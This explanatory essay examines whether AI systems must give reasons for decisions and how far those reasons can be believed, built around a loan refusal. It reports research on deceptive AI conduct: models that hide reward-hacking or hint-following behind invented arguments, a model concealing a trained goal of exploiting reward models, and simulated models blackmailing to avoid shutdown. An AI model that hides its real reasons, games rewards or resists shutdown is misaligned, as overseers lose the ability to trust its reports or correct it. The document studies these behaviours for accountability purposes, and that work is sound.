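# Stated reasons and accountability in AI systems: whether a system must explain its decisions, and how far its explanations can be believed

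## What language models write when they give reasons

A stated reason is text in which an AI system gives grounds for something it has produced or done. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write one for any decision within seconds. The people these systems judge often ask for a reason, as do those who must answer for the systems to a court, regulator or employer. For example, a lender's AI system might read a woman's file, refuse her a hardship loan, and write that her income is too irregular.

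That sentence could be evidence of several things. Her pay may vary from month to month, which she can check against her bank statements. The lender's policy may list irregular income as a ground for refusal, which a regulator can look up. Neither fact establishes that the system refused her because of irregular income, and her only evidence for that is the sentence itself.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a case much like hers in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They told seven language models to act as loan officers, gave them synthetic applications, and compared decisions on versions of the same file that differed in one respect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of an application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in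 the rejection but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Someone who read only the rejection would have found a correct figure and a sensible argument. One flipped pair proves little, since a model's output can vary from run to run. Across 2,500 applications, though, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and when its decision flipped, it cited religion only about one time in eight.

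### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The software that runs the model feeds it all the text so far (the instructions, the loan file and whatever the model has already written) and gets back a probability for every possible token. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A sentence about irregular income takes perhaps ten of these rounds.

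Each round is a forward pass. The tokens enter as long lists of numbers and go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones below it, using weights fixed during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. At the top, every token *i* in the vocabulary gets a score *z*ᵢ, and its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*.

Suppose a language model reads a loan applicant's file and gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. If the software picks the verdict at random according to these probabilities, about three in ten applicants with identical files will get the loan. The model then continues each letter with reasons that fit the verdict drawn. The random draw is part of why an applicant was refused, but no refusal letter includes it among the reasons.

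The network keeps no English record of what it computes during this procedure. A forward pass is arithmetic, with billions of operations for each word (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025), and it ends in a set of probabilities. If the model then writes a sentence about why it refused, further passes of the same kind produce that sentence, and one can ask what caused those words just as one can ask what caused the refusal.

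A model's activations can also hold reasoning steps that it never writes down. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered Austin, and they found a representation of Texas in its activations. When they swapped that representation for California, the answer became Sacramento, so the answer depended on the unwritten step. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey many similar results, in which early layers find an intermediate fact and later layers use it. They call this implicit reasoning, and they call reasoning that the model writes out as tokens explicit. Each pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many implicit steps can follow one another. Writing steps out gets around this limit because the model can read its earlier tokens and use them as external memory.

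A language model's description of how it reached an answer can differ from what it computed, even for simple addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the result and another that worked out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic says its method for tracing the model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts. In 2025, it took a few hours of human work to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is much shorter than a loan file of several pages.

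### Four texts that pass for the model's reasoning

People call at least four kinds of text "the model's reasoning", and the value of each as evidence depends a good deal on when the model wrote it.

| Text | When it appears | Who sees it | Can the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the answer | Developers, if the provider releases it | Yes, but it need not |
| Summary of the chain | Alongside the chain or after it | Developers and users, often only on request | No |
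| After-the-fact explanation | After the answer, when someone asks why | Whoever asked | No |
| Agent's report | After the work, with notes on the way in some systems | Whoever set the task | Finished steps cannot; later steps can |

The chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers. The model reads each token of it when generating later ones, so the chain can affect the answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut pieces out of a model's chain, or inserted mistakes, and then let the model answer. Accuracy fell sharply on hard problems but hardly changed on easy ones, even when the whole chain was removed. A model may also settle on an answer before it writes the words that lead up to it. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude's activations represented candidate rhymes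 for the end of a line of verse before it wrote the line's first word, and it then wrote the line to lead to one of them.

The applicant's letter is part of the model's answer, which can differ from its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in models that had received misleading hints, and found that the answer often leaves out an influence that the chain mentions. The letter's sentence about irregular income could have contributed to the verdict if the lender's template puts "Reason" above "Decision", but not if the order is reversed, because the model then writes the verdict first.

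Often nobody outside the provider can read a model's raw chain of thought, though *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing theirs to both developers and ordinary users. OpenAI releases it for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download and run, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the models it hosts will not offer this for the time being. Developers can ask for a summary from those models, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5. An earlier guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Google also returns only summaries of what it calls its Gemini models' raw thoughts.

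Anthropic's *Thinking*, the technical documentation for current Claude models, gives the most explicit account of such a summary. A different model writes it, and the model that does the reasoning never receives it, so the answer cannot depend on it. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return a summary only if the developer asks for one. Several of these models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer itself. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, and it may well do so, but a lender cannot compare the summary with the reasoning because it holds only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which it cannot read.

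The model writes an after-the-fact explanation when the applicant, or a clerk on her behalf, asks why the system refused her. By then, the model may no longer have access to its original reasoning. In the multi-step conversations that OpenAI describes, the service keeps the questions and answers but discards the reasoning, although developers can pass it back when the model is using tools. Google's models have no access to the thoughts behind earlier turns unless the developer returns an encrypted signature with the next request. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones drop it when the turn ends.

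When a model explains a decision later in the same conversation, it can draw on activations computed from the earlier text, which a human reader of the transcript doesn't have, but its explanation may not use them. If the clerk opens a new session a month later and pastes in the file and the refusal, those activations are gone. The model is then in much the same position as the clerk, reading a decision and proposing grounds that would fit it.

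The fourth text comes from agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Suppose the lender's agent fetches twelve months of bank statements, runs an affordability calculation, closes the file, and reports that it did all this and refused the application because the income was too irregular. A log can confirm or contradict the agent's claims about what it did, such as fetching the statements, but its claim about why it refused is a stated reason like any other. Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have found and what they will do next. The software feeds each update back to the model in full, so later steps can depend on it, but the person gets a summary at most. The models can also skip these updates, and Anthropic warns that they write fewer in long chains of tool use, where a supervisor would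 probably want them most.

### What training rewards

Developers shape all of these texts through training, first by imitation and then by reward. In the first stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss is −log *p*, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A model trained on enough letters about credit becomes good at writing the reasons lenders give, such as irregular income. But the people who wrote those letters were explaining decisions made by people and banks. The loss compares the model's predictions with their words, and no term in it refers to the model's own activations. Anthropic suggests that Claude may say it carried the one because it learned to explain sums from what people write about them, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide.

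A later stage of training rewards correct answers. The model writes a chain and an answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes all the tokens of successful attempts more likely, including those in the chain, so a chain that precedes a correct answer is reinforced whatever it contains. There is a decent argument that this should still help with faithfulness (how accurately a stated reason describes what produced the output), because a model that needs its chain to solve a hard problem has to do its reasoning there. Anthropic tested this argument by training a Claude model on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness on its tests rose at first, then levelled off well short of complete even as training continued.

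The same researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a planted hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. They often wrote out an argument for the wrong answer. The questions were multiple-choice and easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, so the result is weaker evidence about hard problems. It does show that rewarding a model for its answers can change how it chooses them with almost no change in how it explains them.

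A third kind of training probably matters more for refusal letters, because they have no answer key. People compare or score the model's responses, or a second model (a reward model) does it for them, and the developer trains the first model to score higher. The scorer sees the file, the letter and perhaps the chain, but not what caused the verdict. If one letter gives the real cause clumsily and another gives a respectable cause well, a rater cannot tell which is accurate and will tend to prefer the one that reads better. This training therefore favours plausibility, which is how convincing a reason is to its reader.

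That is an inference from what raters can see, and no experiment described here measures how strong the effect is. But one of Anthropic's cases shows that a model can aim for high scores without disclosing it. Researchers there deliberately trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models. The model tended not to reveal this goal when they asked about it directly, but they found traces of the goal in its activations.

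None of the three directly rewards the model for describing its own computation accurately. A developer could add such a reward, but only for cases where somebody already knows what caused the model's output, for instance because they planted the cause.

These accounts can still be true as a by-product, and some plainly are. When Claude worked through a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step that its chain of thought described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation that researchers could find no trace of. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) documents that models that misbehave in tests also often write down what they are doing, including lines such as "Let's hack". But the applicant may not be able to tell an accurate reason from an invented one by reading it.

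Her case raises two separate questions. The first is whether a lender that uses such a system must give her a reason in order to be accountable for the refusal, or to learn from it. The second is whether she can believe the reason she gets. The sentence about irregular income might satisfy every rule that requires a reason and still be wrong about why the system turned her down.

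## What it means to hold someone to account

Whether an accountable lender must give its applicant a reason depends on what "accountable" means, and people use the word loosely. A company that calls itself accountable usually means that it behaves well and has nothing to hide. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can call another to account. The mechanism is more useful to a refused applicant because it gives her somewhere to take a complaint.

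### The parts of the relation

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union institutions answer to anybody, so he kept the definition narrow enough to check which of these parts a real arrangement lacks. The same check works for the loan refusal.

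The actor can be a person or an organisation, and for now we assume it is the lender. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as the applicant herself, an ombudsman who takes complaints about banks, the financial regulator or a court. Public bodies often face several forums that want different information and apply different standards, and a lender's position is similar. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change. A regulator may care more about whether the lender turns down one religious group more often than another, which no single letter could reveal. The sentence about irregular income might be a fair answer to the applicant but almost useless to the regulator.

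The lender must also be obliged to give the account. A statute, a contract or the lender's own promise to review complaints can create that obligation. A page on the lender's website about responsible lending doesn't count, because the lender is free to write what it likes there and addresses it to no one in particular.

The lender then explains the refusal and defends it as proper. The applicant can reply by asking which months looked irregular and whether anyone noticed that two of them fell during her maternity leave. If the letter comes from an address that accepts no replies, and nobody at the lender will discuss it, this part of the relation is missing. After the questions, the forum judges whether the refusal was right.

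Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences. Some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens thinks the actor must at least risk a sanction, since otherwise it is only providing information. He still prefers the broader word "consequences", because in many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to punish but still gets people redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. A consequence can be a fine or bad publicity. It can also be the forum's power to block or amend the decision, which is probably what the applicant wants.

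### Four things that resemble accountability

A party can cause a refusal without being accountable for it. If a payroll company's mistake made the applicant's income look irregular, the company helped cause the refusal, but it may not owe her an account of the lender's decision. The reverse is routine in parliamentary systems, where ministers answer to parliament for things that civil servants did without asking them.

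Legal liability is exposure to a legal remedy, such as an order to pay compensation. Under strict liability, a company can be made to pay for harm without being at fault and without ever explaining itself. A minister, by contrast, may have to resign after failing to satisfy parliament even though she broke no law.

Transparency lets people see what an organisation does. A lender that publishes its credit policy, the instructions it gives its model and its approval rates is transparent, but it is unaccountable if nobody has the standing to question it about them. Bovens regards openness as a very important precondition of accountability because forums need information, but openness alone doesn't create a forum. A lender can also be accountable without being transparent to the public, if it opens its files in confidence to a regulator that questions and fines it.

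Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the steps that led to a result. A log might record which version of the model read the file and which bank statements it fetched first. That makes the decision traceable, but nobody is accountable unless someone has to answer for what is in the log. A loan officer who kept no notes could still be held to account if she had to defend her refusals to the branch manager.

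### Who can sensibly be asked

Philosophers call a person answerable for something if it would make sense to demand their reasons for it, even where no forum exists to do so. The philosopher Angela Smith argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) that to be morally responsible for something is to be open to a demand to justify it, at least in principle, since there may be nobody entitled to make the demand. Smith isn't responsible for her height in this sense, because someone who asks why she is so short can only be asking for an explanation, not a justification. On her view, the demand makes sense for anything that reflects a person's judgements about reasons, including deliberate acts, most beliefs and emotions, and many unintentional omissions.

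Someone can be answerable for a decision without being blameworthy for it. A loan officer who refuses a loan that the applicant could never repay is still answerable for the refusal, even though she has a good reason for it. She would be blameworthy only if the refusal also violated some moral norm. So asking a lender for its reasons doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing.

Smith was replying to David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and reused its main title. Shoemaker thinks there are three kinds of responsibility. A mother may still care for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her care is attributable to her because it shows who she is, but Shoemaker thinks she isn't answerable for it because she has no reasons that she thinks justify it. People are answerable when others can assess the reasons they think justify their conduct.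 They are accountable when they are liable to sanctions for violating the basic demands of a relationship.

To separate the last two, Shoemaker imagines a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her hints that she would like something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the stories involve two kinds of responsibility, while Smith thinks they involve the same kind and George's offence is just worse in the second. She points out that Martha could lose her temper over the carnations too, and it is hard to see how Martha's mood could change the kind of responsibility George bears. Smith seems right about George, but Shoemaker's accountability differs from Bovens's because it concerns when a moral sanction is fitting and doesn't require anyone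 to report to a forum.

Smith and Shoemaker were writing about people. Applying Smith's test to the loan system means asking whether a refusal reflects the model's own evaluation of reasons. The text can look like such an evaluation, as when Claude Sonnet 4 weighed an applicant's debts against her creditworthiness. But Smith doesn't let a person's declared beliefs settle what that person treats as a reason. Someone with sincere egalitarian convictions may still treat an applicant's race as a reason not to hire her, and Smith holds that person answerable for it. By the same standard, a fluent justification doesn't establish that the model makes the judgement it has written down. This doubt doesn't arise for the people at the lender. They chose to let the system refuse applicants and chose the grounds in the policy, so it makes sense to ask them why.

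### Having a reason and acting on it

Someone who demands a reason may want to know what justifies the act or what led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls these normative and motivating reasons, and gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to impose it. But the government might have imposed it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

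The encyclopedia adds a third kind, the explanatory reason, to deal with mistakes. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. He saw the infidelity as his reason, but his belief in it explains the killing. A loan refusal can go wrong in a similar way. If the system refused the applicant because of the payroll company's error, her income was never irregular and the refusal was unjustified, but "irregular income" correctly points to what went wrong.

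The opposite failure is harder to detect. A person may do something he has a reason to do without doing it for that reason, a point given its classic statement in Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). For example, a human loan officer may know that an applicant's pay varies and that the lender's policy treats this as a ground for refusal, but turn her down because he dislikes her religion. Her varying pay was a respectable reason to refuse the loan, but it played no part in his decision.

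A person can have one reason to do something and yet do it for another. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that the reason they acted on is the one that caused the action. On his view, the beliefs and attitudes that make an action reasonable explain it only if they also cause it. His main argument was that there is no real alternative account of the "because" in such explanations. This went against a widely accepted view at the time. As Davidson (2001) recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events*, his opponents held that causal claims depend on general laws and induction, while we can usually know why someone acted without relying on either. He agreed that explaining an action by its reasons doesn't essentially involve laws, but denied that this kept reasons from being causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, credits him with restoring the causal view as the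 dominant one. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, offers a different account. But one can reject Davidson's theory and still accept that having a reason is different from acting on it.

Davidson's reasons are made of beliefs and attitudes, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. But the distinction between justification and explanation doesn't depend on them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a notion from earlier work on human control of machines. In that work, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose the applicant's pay really is irregular and the policy lists irregular pay, but the system refused her because of a sentence about her religion and would have refused her on a steady salary too. The reason stated in her letter is then true as a justification, because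 the lender had a proper ground for refusing her, but false as an explanation.

The tracking test can mislead if irregular pay and religion were both at work and either would have been enough for a refusal, because changing one of them leaves the refusal in place and makes that factor look irrelevant. In the simpler case, where only one was at work, the test distinguishes the two readings of the letter, while the applicant's bank statements are relevant only to the justification.

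### Who has to answer

This section has so far treated the lender as the actor, but many people contributed to the refusal. One company trained the model, and another may have written its instructions and the template for the letter. The lender's credit department wrote the policy, and a manager approved the arrangement. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways forums handle it. They can treat the organisation as a single actor. They can start with the person at the top, who then questions subordinates. They can pick any member and hold that person answerable for everything, which is quick but usually unfair. Or they can judge each person by what he or she contributed, which is fairest but requires the forum to find out who did what.

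Treating the lender as a single actor is by far the easiest approach for the applicant, because she doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the model's training or in the template. The lender can investigate that itself, since it has a contract with the developer and access to its own records. It then acts as the forum that holds its suppliers to account, while remaining the actor that is accountable to her.

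Baum and colleagues argue on moral grounds that whoever puts an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they could have set its rules beforehand, including when it must stop and hand over to a human. Unlike strict liability, which is a duty to pay, this duty is to give an account of what the agent did. The argument is strongest where the person had real influence over the agent's limits, and weaker for a small lender that bought a finished product with few settings to change.

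Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the idea to AI, with loan decisions among his examples. His test requires that a forum be able to get information about what the agent did, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. He also cites Lindberg's narrower view of sanctions, which counts only those for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On Lindberg's view, a regulator enforces accountability when it fines a lender for withholding its reasons, but not when it fines the lender for refusing the loan.

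Kun thinks too much of today's AI fails his test. His example is the Houston Independent School District, which rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm based on their pupils' test results and used the ratings in decisions about dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a rating, so the district couldn't have given a teacher a proper account of her rating even if it had wanted to. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

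Even Kun's example of success is incomplete. In 2020, outside auditors examined pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job candidates, and were satisfied with its checks for discrimination. The company gave the auditors information and help with its code, and they published their findings. But Kun notes that the auditors made their judgement without debating it with the company, and that publication was the only sanction.

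Kun sometimes treats the AI, which nobody can question, as the actor. But when he describes how the mechanism should work, the forum puts its questions about the AI to a "responsible party", such as the company that develops it. The choice of actor affects what it takes to pass his test. If the model is the actor, the first two parts of the test look easy, because a chatbot attached to the loan system could supply information and discuss the refusal for as long as the applicant liked. But this would only give her more after-the-fact explanation. If the lender is the actor, someone there has to be able to discuss the decision with her, and that person will need to know more about it than the chatbot's replies contain.

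### The model as a stand-in

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating the model as a "proxy actor" for the purposes of an audit. They don't claim that it is a moral agent or a legal person, and they accept that AI systems lack the standing to be real actors. The model's written reasons serve as its account, which auditors use to trace its conduct back to the data and instructions that shaped it.

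They tested this on three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset built largely on Reddit discussions, and another copy on reversed versions of the rules. They gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as what a personal assistant should do when it discovers its user is hiding an addiction from a partner. The copies trained on reversed rules more often gave self-interested justifications, while the original models' justifications were based on safety. Instructions in the prompt could bring out or suppress this pattern.

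The result supports using stated reasons across many cases to give an auditor a clue to what the model was trained on. It doesn't establish that a given rationale explains the decision it accompanies. If a prompt can suppress the pattern, a lender that writes the prompt has some control over how respectable the reasons look.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the accuracy of the rationales AI systems give. They reply, citing Bovens, that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the actor's unobservable inner processes. This understates the forum's role. In Bovens's account, the forum judges the actor's conduct and can also question whether the information it receives is adequate. For example, a tribunal that hears a loan officer's explanation can also ask for his emails.

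### Whether a model can be sanctioned

A model that served as a full actor would also have to face consequences, and arguably it can. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, and that doesn't require anyone to suffer. Kun holds that accountability aims to improve future conduct, with reward and punishment only as tools, and in some cases he counts an update to the AI as part of the sanction. If a regulator found religious bias and had the developer retrain the model, the next applicant might get a fairer decision. Given Kun's aim, that would be a success even without any punishment.

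But much of a sanction's effect comes before anyone imposes it. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their policies. A lender that expects a fine for bias, for example, has a reason to look for it. The threat of withdrawal by a regulator doesn't make a model with fixed weights read files more carefully. Economic theories of delegation assume an agent with interests of its own, which incentives can align with its instructions. Baum and colleagues think this assumption doesn't apply to AI agents, whose dispositions may depart from their instructions without being driven by such interests.

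There is, however, some evidence that the prospect of a consequence can change what a model does. Nguyen and colleagues cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems with harmless corporate goals resorted to threats, including blackmail, to avoid a shutdown. The prospect of shutdown made their conduct worse, and the simulations don't show whether a model loses anything when someone switches it off.

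In Bovens's terms, retraining is probably better described as control than as accountability. Control includes every way of directing conduct, including plain orders, and it becomes accountability only when the actor has to explain and justify itself. A developer can retrain a model without asking for its reasons, just as an owner can train a dog to stop chewing the furniture, and the developer or the lender bears the cost. Treating the model as the party under sanction is also risky in practice, because a lender could replace the model and declare the matter closed without fixing the policy and the missing checks that let the bias through.

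The lender is the better candidate for the actor, and it would have its own claim against the developer if the model was at fault. When the lender sends the letter, it adopts the sentence about irregular income as an account of its own conduct, though it may have no better grounds than the applicant for believing that sentence.

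## Whether accountability requires stated reasons

It is natural to think that nobody can hold the lender to account for the refusal unless someone states why the system refused. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. To hold someone to account is to judge their conduct against a standard.
2. Some standards turn on why the decider decided as it did.
3. To apply one of those standards, the forum must learn the decider's reasons.
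4. The forum can learn them only if the decider articulates them.

It follows that wherever the standard turns on why, accountability requires the decider to articulate its reasons.

Bovens's definition obliges the actor to explain and justify its conduct, but the lender's account needn't contain the model's reasons. A manager could tell the ombudsman that nobody knows why the system turned this applicant down, describe how the lender tests the system, and offer her a fresh decision by a person. The ombudsman may well find this inadequate, but it is still an account, and the ombudsman can question it. The four-premise argument therefore has to establish the stronger claim that no account can be enough if it leaves out the reasons for the refusal.

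The first premise is hard to dispute if the standard doesn't have to exist beforehand. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk takes up Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic and agent-centred accountability. Forensic accountability means assessing conduct against existing norms, as a court does. Agent-centred accountability means that the people on whose behalf someone acts can demand an account and decide what to judge it by. Voters can turn against a government over a policy that broke no rule, but they still judge it by some standard.

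### Standards that leave reasons out

The second premise is true only because it is limited to "some" standards. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report from a Harvard working group, describes areas where American law does not require reasons. Under strict product liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without the court asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The rule puts the burden of inspecting and testing on manufacturers, which have the expertise, rather than on their customers.

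A manufacturer that pays compensation without explaining its conduct isn't accountable in Bovens's sense, but a standard for outcomes can also be part of an accountability relationship. Suppose a regulator requires that the lender's system misread income in no more than 1% of files, and checks a sample against the applicants' bank statements. If the lender misses the target, the regulator can summon its managers, ask what they did to test the system, and fine the company. The managers have to explain their own conduct, but nobody needs to know why the system refused any particular applicant.

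The law doesn't demand reasons for every serious decision either. Nobody can compel an American jury to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for this: jurors who had to answer to the public might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and challenges to their reasoning would clog the courts and weaken confidence in trials. But a judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge mistakes. The jury isn't a counterexample to the argument, because it is hardly accountable in Bovens's sense. Its exemption shows that the law sometimes gives up accountability for other goals.

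Still, some standards, such as a rule against refusing people because of their religion, depend on the reason for a decision. Two lenders could refuse identical applicants on identical facts, and only the one that refused because of religion would have broken the rule.

### Deciding a case without the reasons

Under the third premise, a forum that applies such a rule must learn the decider's reasons, but courts can sometimes decide cases without learning them. In most American discrimination cases, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the complainant must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to offer a competing explanation. In a few areas, including employment and housing, statistical evidence that the decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or gender is enough. An employer that then has no convincing explanation can lose even though nobody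 has established why it rejected anyone. Courts can also draw an inference against a party that could have supplied missing information, or hold it liable for keeping unreasonably poor records.

A forum can reach a judgement without stated reasons, as long as it has a rule about who loses when they are missing. A lender that loses under such a rule has failed to show that its reasons were proper, though they may have been. That seems fair enough for a company that chose the system and decided what to log, but it would be harsher on a single loan officer whose employer kept no files.

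### What a paired test can prove

The fourth premise, that a forum can learn a decider's reasons only from the decider's own words, is the weakest, at least for software. It is too strong even for people, because a tribunal can infer a manager's reasons from his emails or from the other people he turned down. Software can be tested more directly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects a loan system of using race could resubmit the same applications with only the race changed and see whether the decisions change. This test requires neither the system's code nor an explanation from it.

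In a hypothetical audit, the auditor prepares 1,000 pairs of applications. The two files in each pair are identical except that one has a postcode in the Riverside district and the other has one in Hillside. The system approves 62% of the Riverside files and 48% of the Hillside files.

| | Hillside file approved | Hillside file refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside file approved | 460 | 160 | 620 |
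| Riverside file refused | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

In 820 pairs, both files got the same verdict. If the postcode made no difference, the other 180 would favour each district about equally often, so Riverside would be favoured in about 90, with a standard deviation of 6.7. It was favoured in 160, more than ten standard deviations above that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Income, debts and employment are the same within each pair, so they can't explain the gap either, and the postcode must have caused it.

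This holds for one version of the model, with one set of instructions, on files like the auditor's. If real applicants are different, the gap in practice may be wider or narrower. The test also doesn't show why the postcode matters. The model might be using it as a proxy for religion or local house prices, and the lender's policy might even allow it to consider the area. But the lender now has to answer for the gap, whatever reasons its letters give.

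Suppose our applicant lives in Hillside. The system refused 520 Hillside files, and 160 of them would have succeeded with a Riverside postcode. If all she knows is that she is one of the 520, the chance that her address made the difference is 160 in 520, or 31%. With no other evidence, a court that decides on the balance of probabilities would have to reject her claim and those of the other 519, although about 160 of the 520 claims would be right.

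The two approval rates alone give even less information about her. They fix the difference between the two groups of split pairs at 140, but not the size of either group. Anywhere from 140 to all 520 of the refused Hillside files could have been approved with a Riverside postcode. And if the system draws its verdicts at random, every file might have a 62% chance of approval with a Riverside postcode and a 48% chance with a Hillside one. About 322 pairs would then split in Riverside's favour and 182 in Hillside's. The gap would still be 14 points, but the Hillside postcode would have lowered everyone's chance of approval without determining anyone's outcome.

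Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that aggregate evidence cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. The lender could come closer to establishing it by running the applicant's own file with the other postcode, if it has kept the file and still has the same model. The forum would learn from either kind of evidence about a factor that the system never stated, which is enough to refute the fourth premise as a general claim.

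A stated reason can still help in practice by giving an investigator somewhere to start, even if it later turns out to be wrong. Somebody has to think of testing the postcode, and a loan file contains hundreds of other details that could matter, alone or in combination.

### Guarantees, statistics and explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as one of three tools for holding AI systems to account, along with statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system follows a certain procedure. People trust encryption because of such guarantees, and a lottery can be fair because it follows a fixed process, even though nobody can fully explain why a given number came up. A guarantee is the best of the three tools where it is possible, but it requires both the problem and the solution to be completely specified, and they rarely are. The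 lender could guarantee that its software removes the postcode before the model processes the file, but it would struggle to guarantee that the model doesn't use where the applicant lives, because the shops listed on her bank statements could reveal it.

Statistical evidence works well when people can specify the outcome they care about and can wait until there are some bad outcomes to measure. It may be the only evidence of subtle discrimination. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation suits cases where the aims are not clear in advance or the inputs might be wrong. For example, comparing postcodes would not have uncovered the payroll company's mistake, but a letter about irregular income gives the applicant a reason to check her pay records.

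However, they count something as an explanation only if it lets an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the decision, and they would check it by altering the inputs. The decision that the explanation predicts should match the system's actual decision, both on the applicant's file and on files that differ slightly from it. If the explanation is that irregular income decided her case, then evening out her monthly pay and changing nothing else should get her the loan. If the system still refuses, the explanation is wrong. They were writing in 2017, before chat assistants, and had in mind a separate explanation program whose accuracy a regulator could measure in this way. A sentence that a model writes about itself might pass the same check, but its fluency is no reason to expect that it will.

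"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommends that, for now, AI systems should have to explain themselves in the situations where the law already requires people to. It warns that a broader duty could burden small companies and push others towards systems that are easy to explain but less accurate.

### The person who acts on the recommendation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems should give reasons, starting from the position of the person who has to act on a system's output. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system that recommends against April because she is a Black woman. The system has passed accreditation, and he has no reason to suspect it of bias. They think somebody should be morally responsible for such a decision, in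 Shoemaker's sense of being a fitting target for blame. The prospect of blame makes people careful, and April should have someone who can admit the wrong and make amends.

The developers may not be responsible, because they may have built the best system they could and still been unable to foresee this output. That is why Baum and colleagues want a person to make the final decision. But a person is responsible for an act only if they can know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April's application, but unless he has some access to what led to the system's output, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her.

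In a second version of the story, Herbert has already placed April among his top three candidates when the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either following or overruling the system would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it matches what he already thinks, and undermines his responsibility when it doesn't.

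This is a good argument for giving Herbert more information, but he might be able to use test results instead of reasons. They reply that test results don't show what role a factor played. Suppose the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. It might have counted the bribe against her, or it might only have stopped counting her degree in her favour. Further tests could distinguish the two, for example by removing the degree as well, but a manager with a stack of applications is unlikely to run them. A sentence stating how the bribe affected the decision would save him the trouble.

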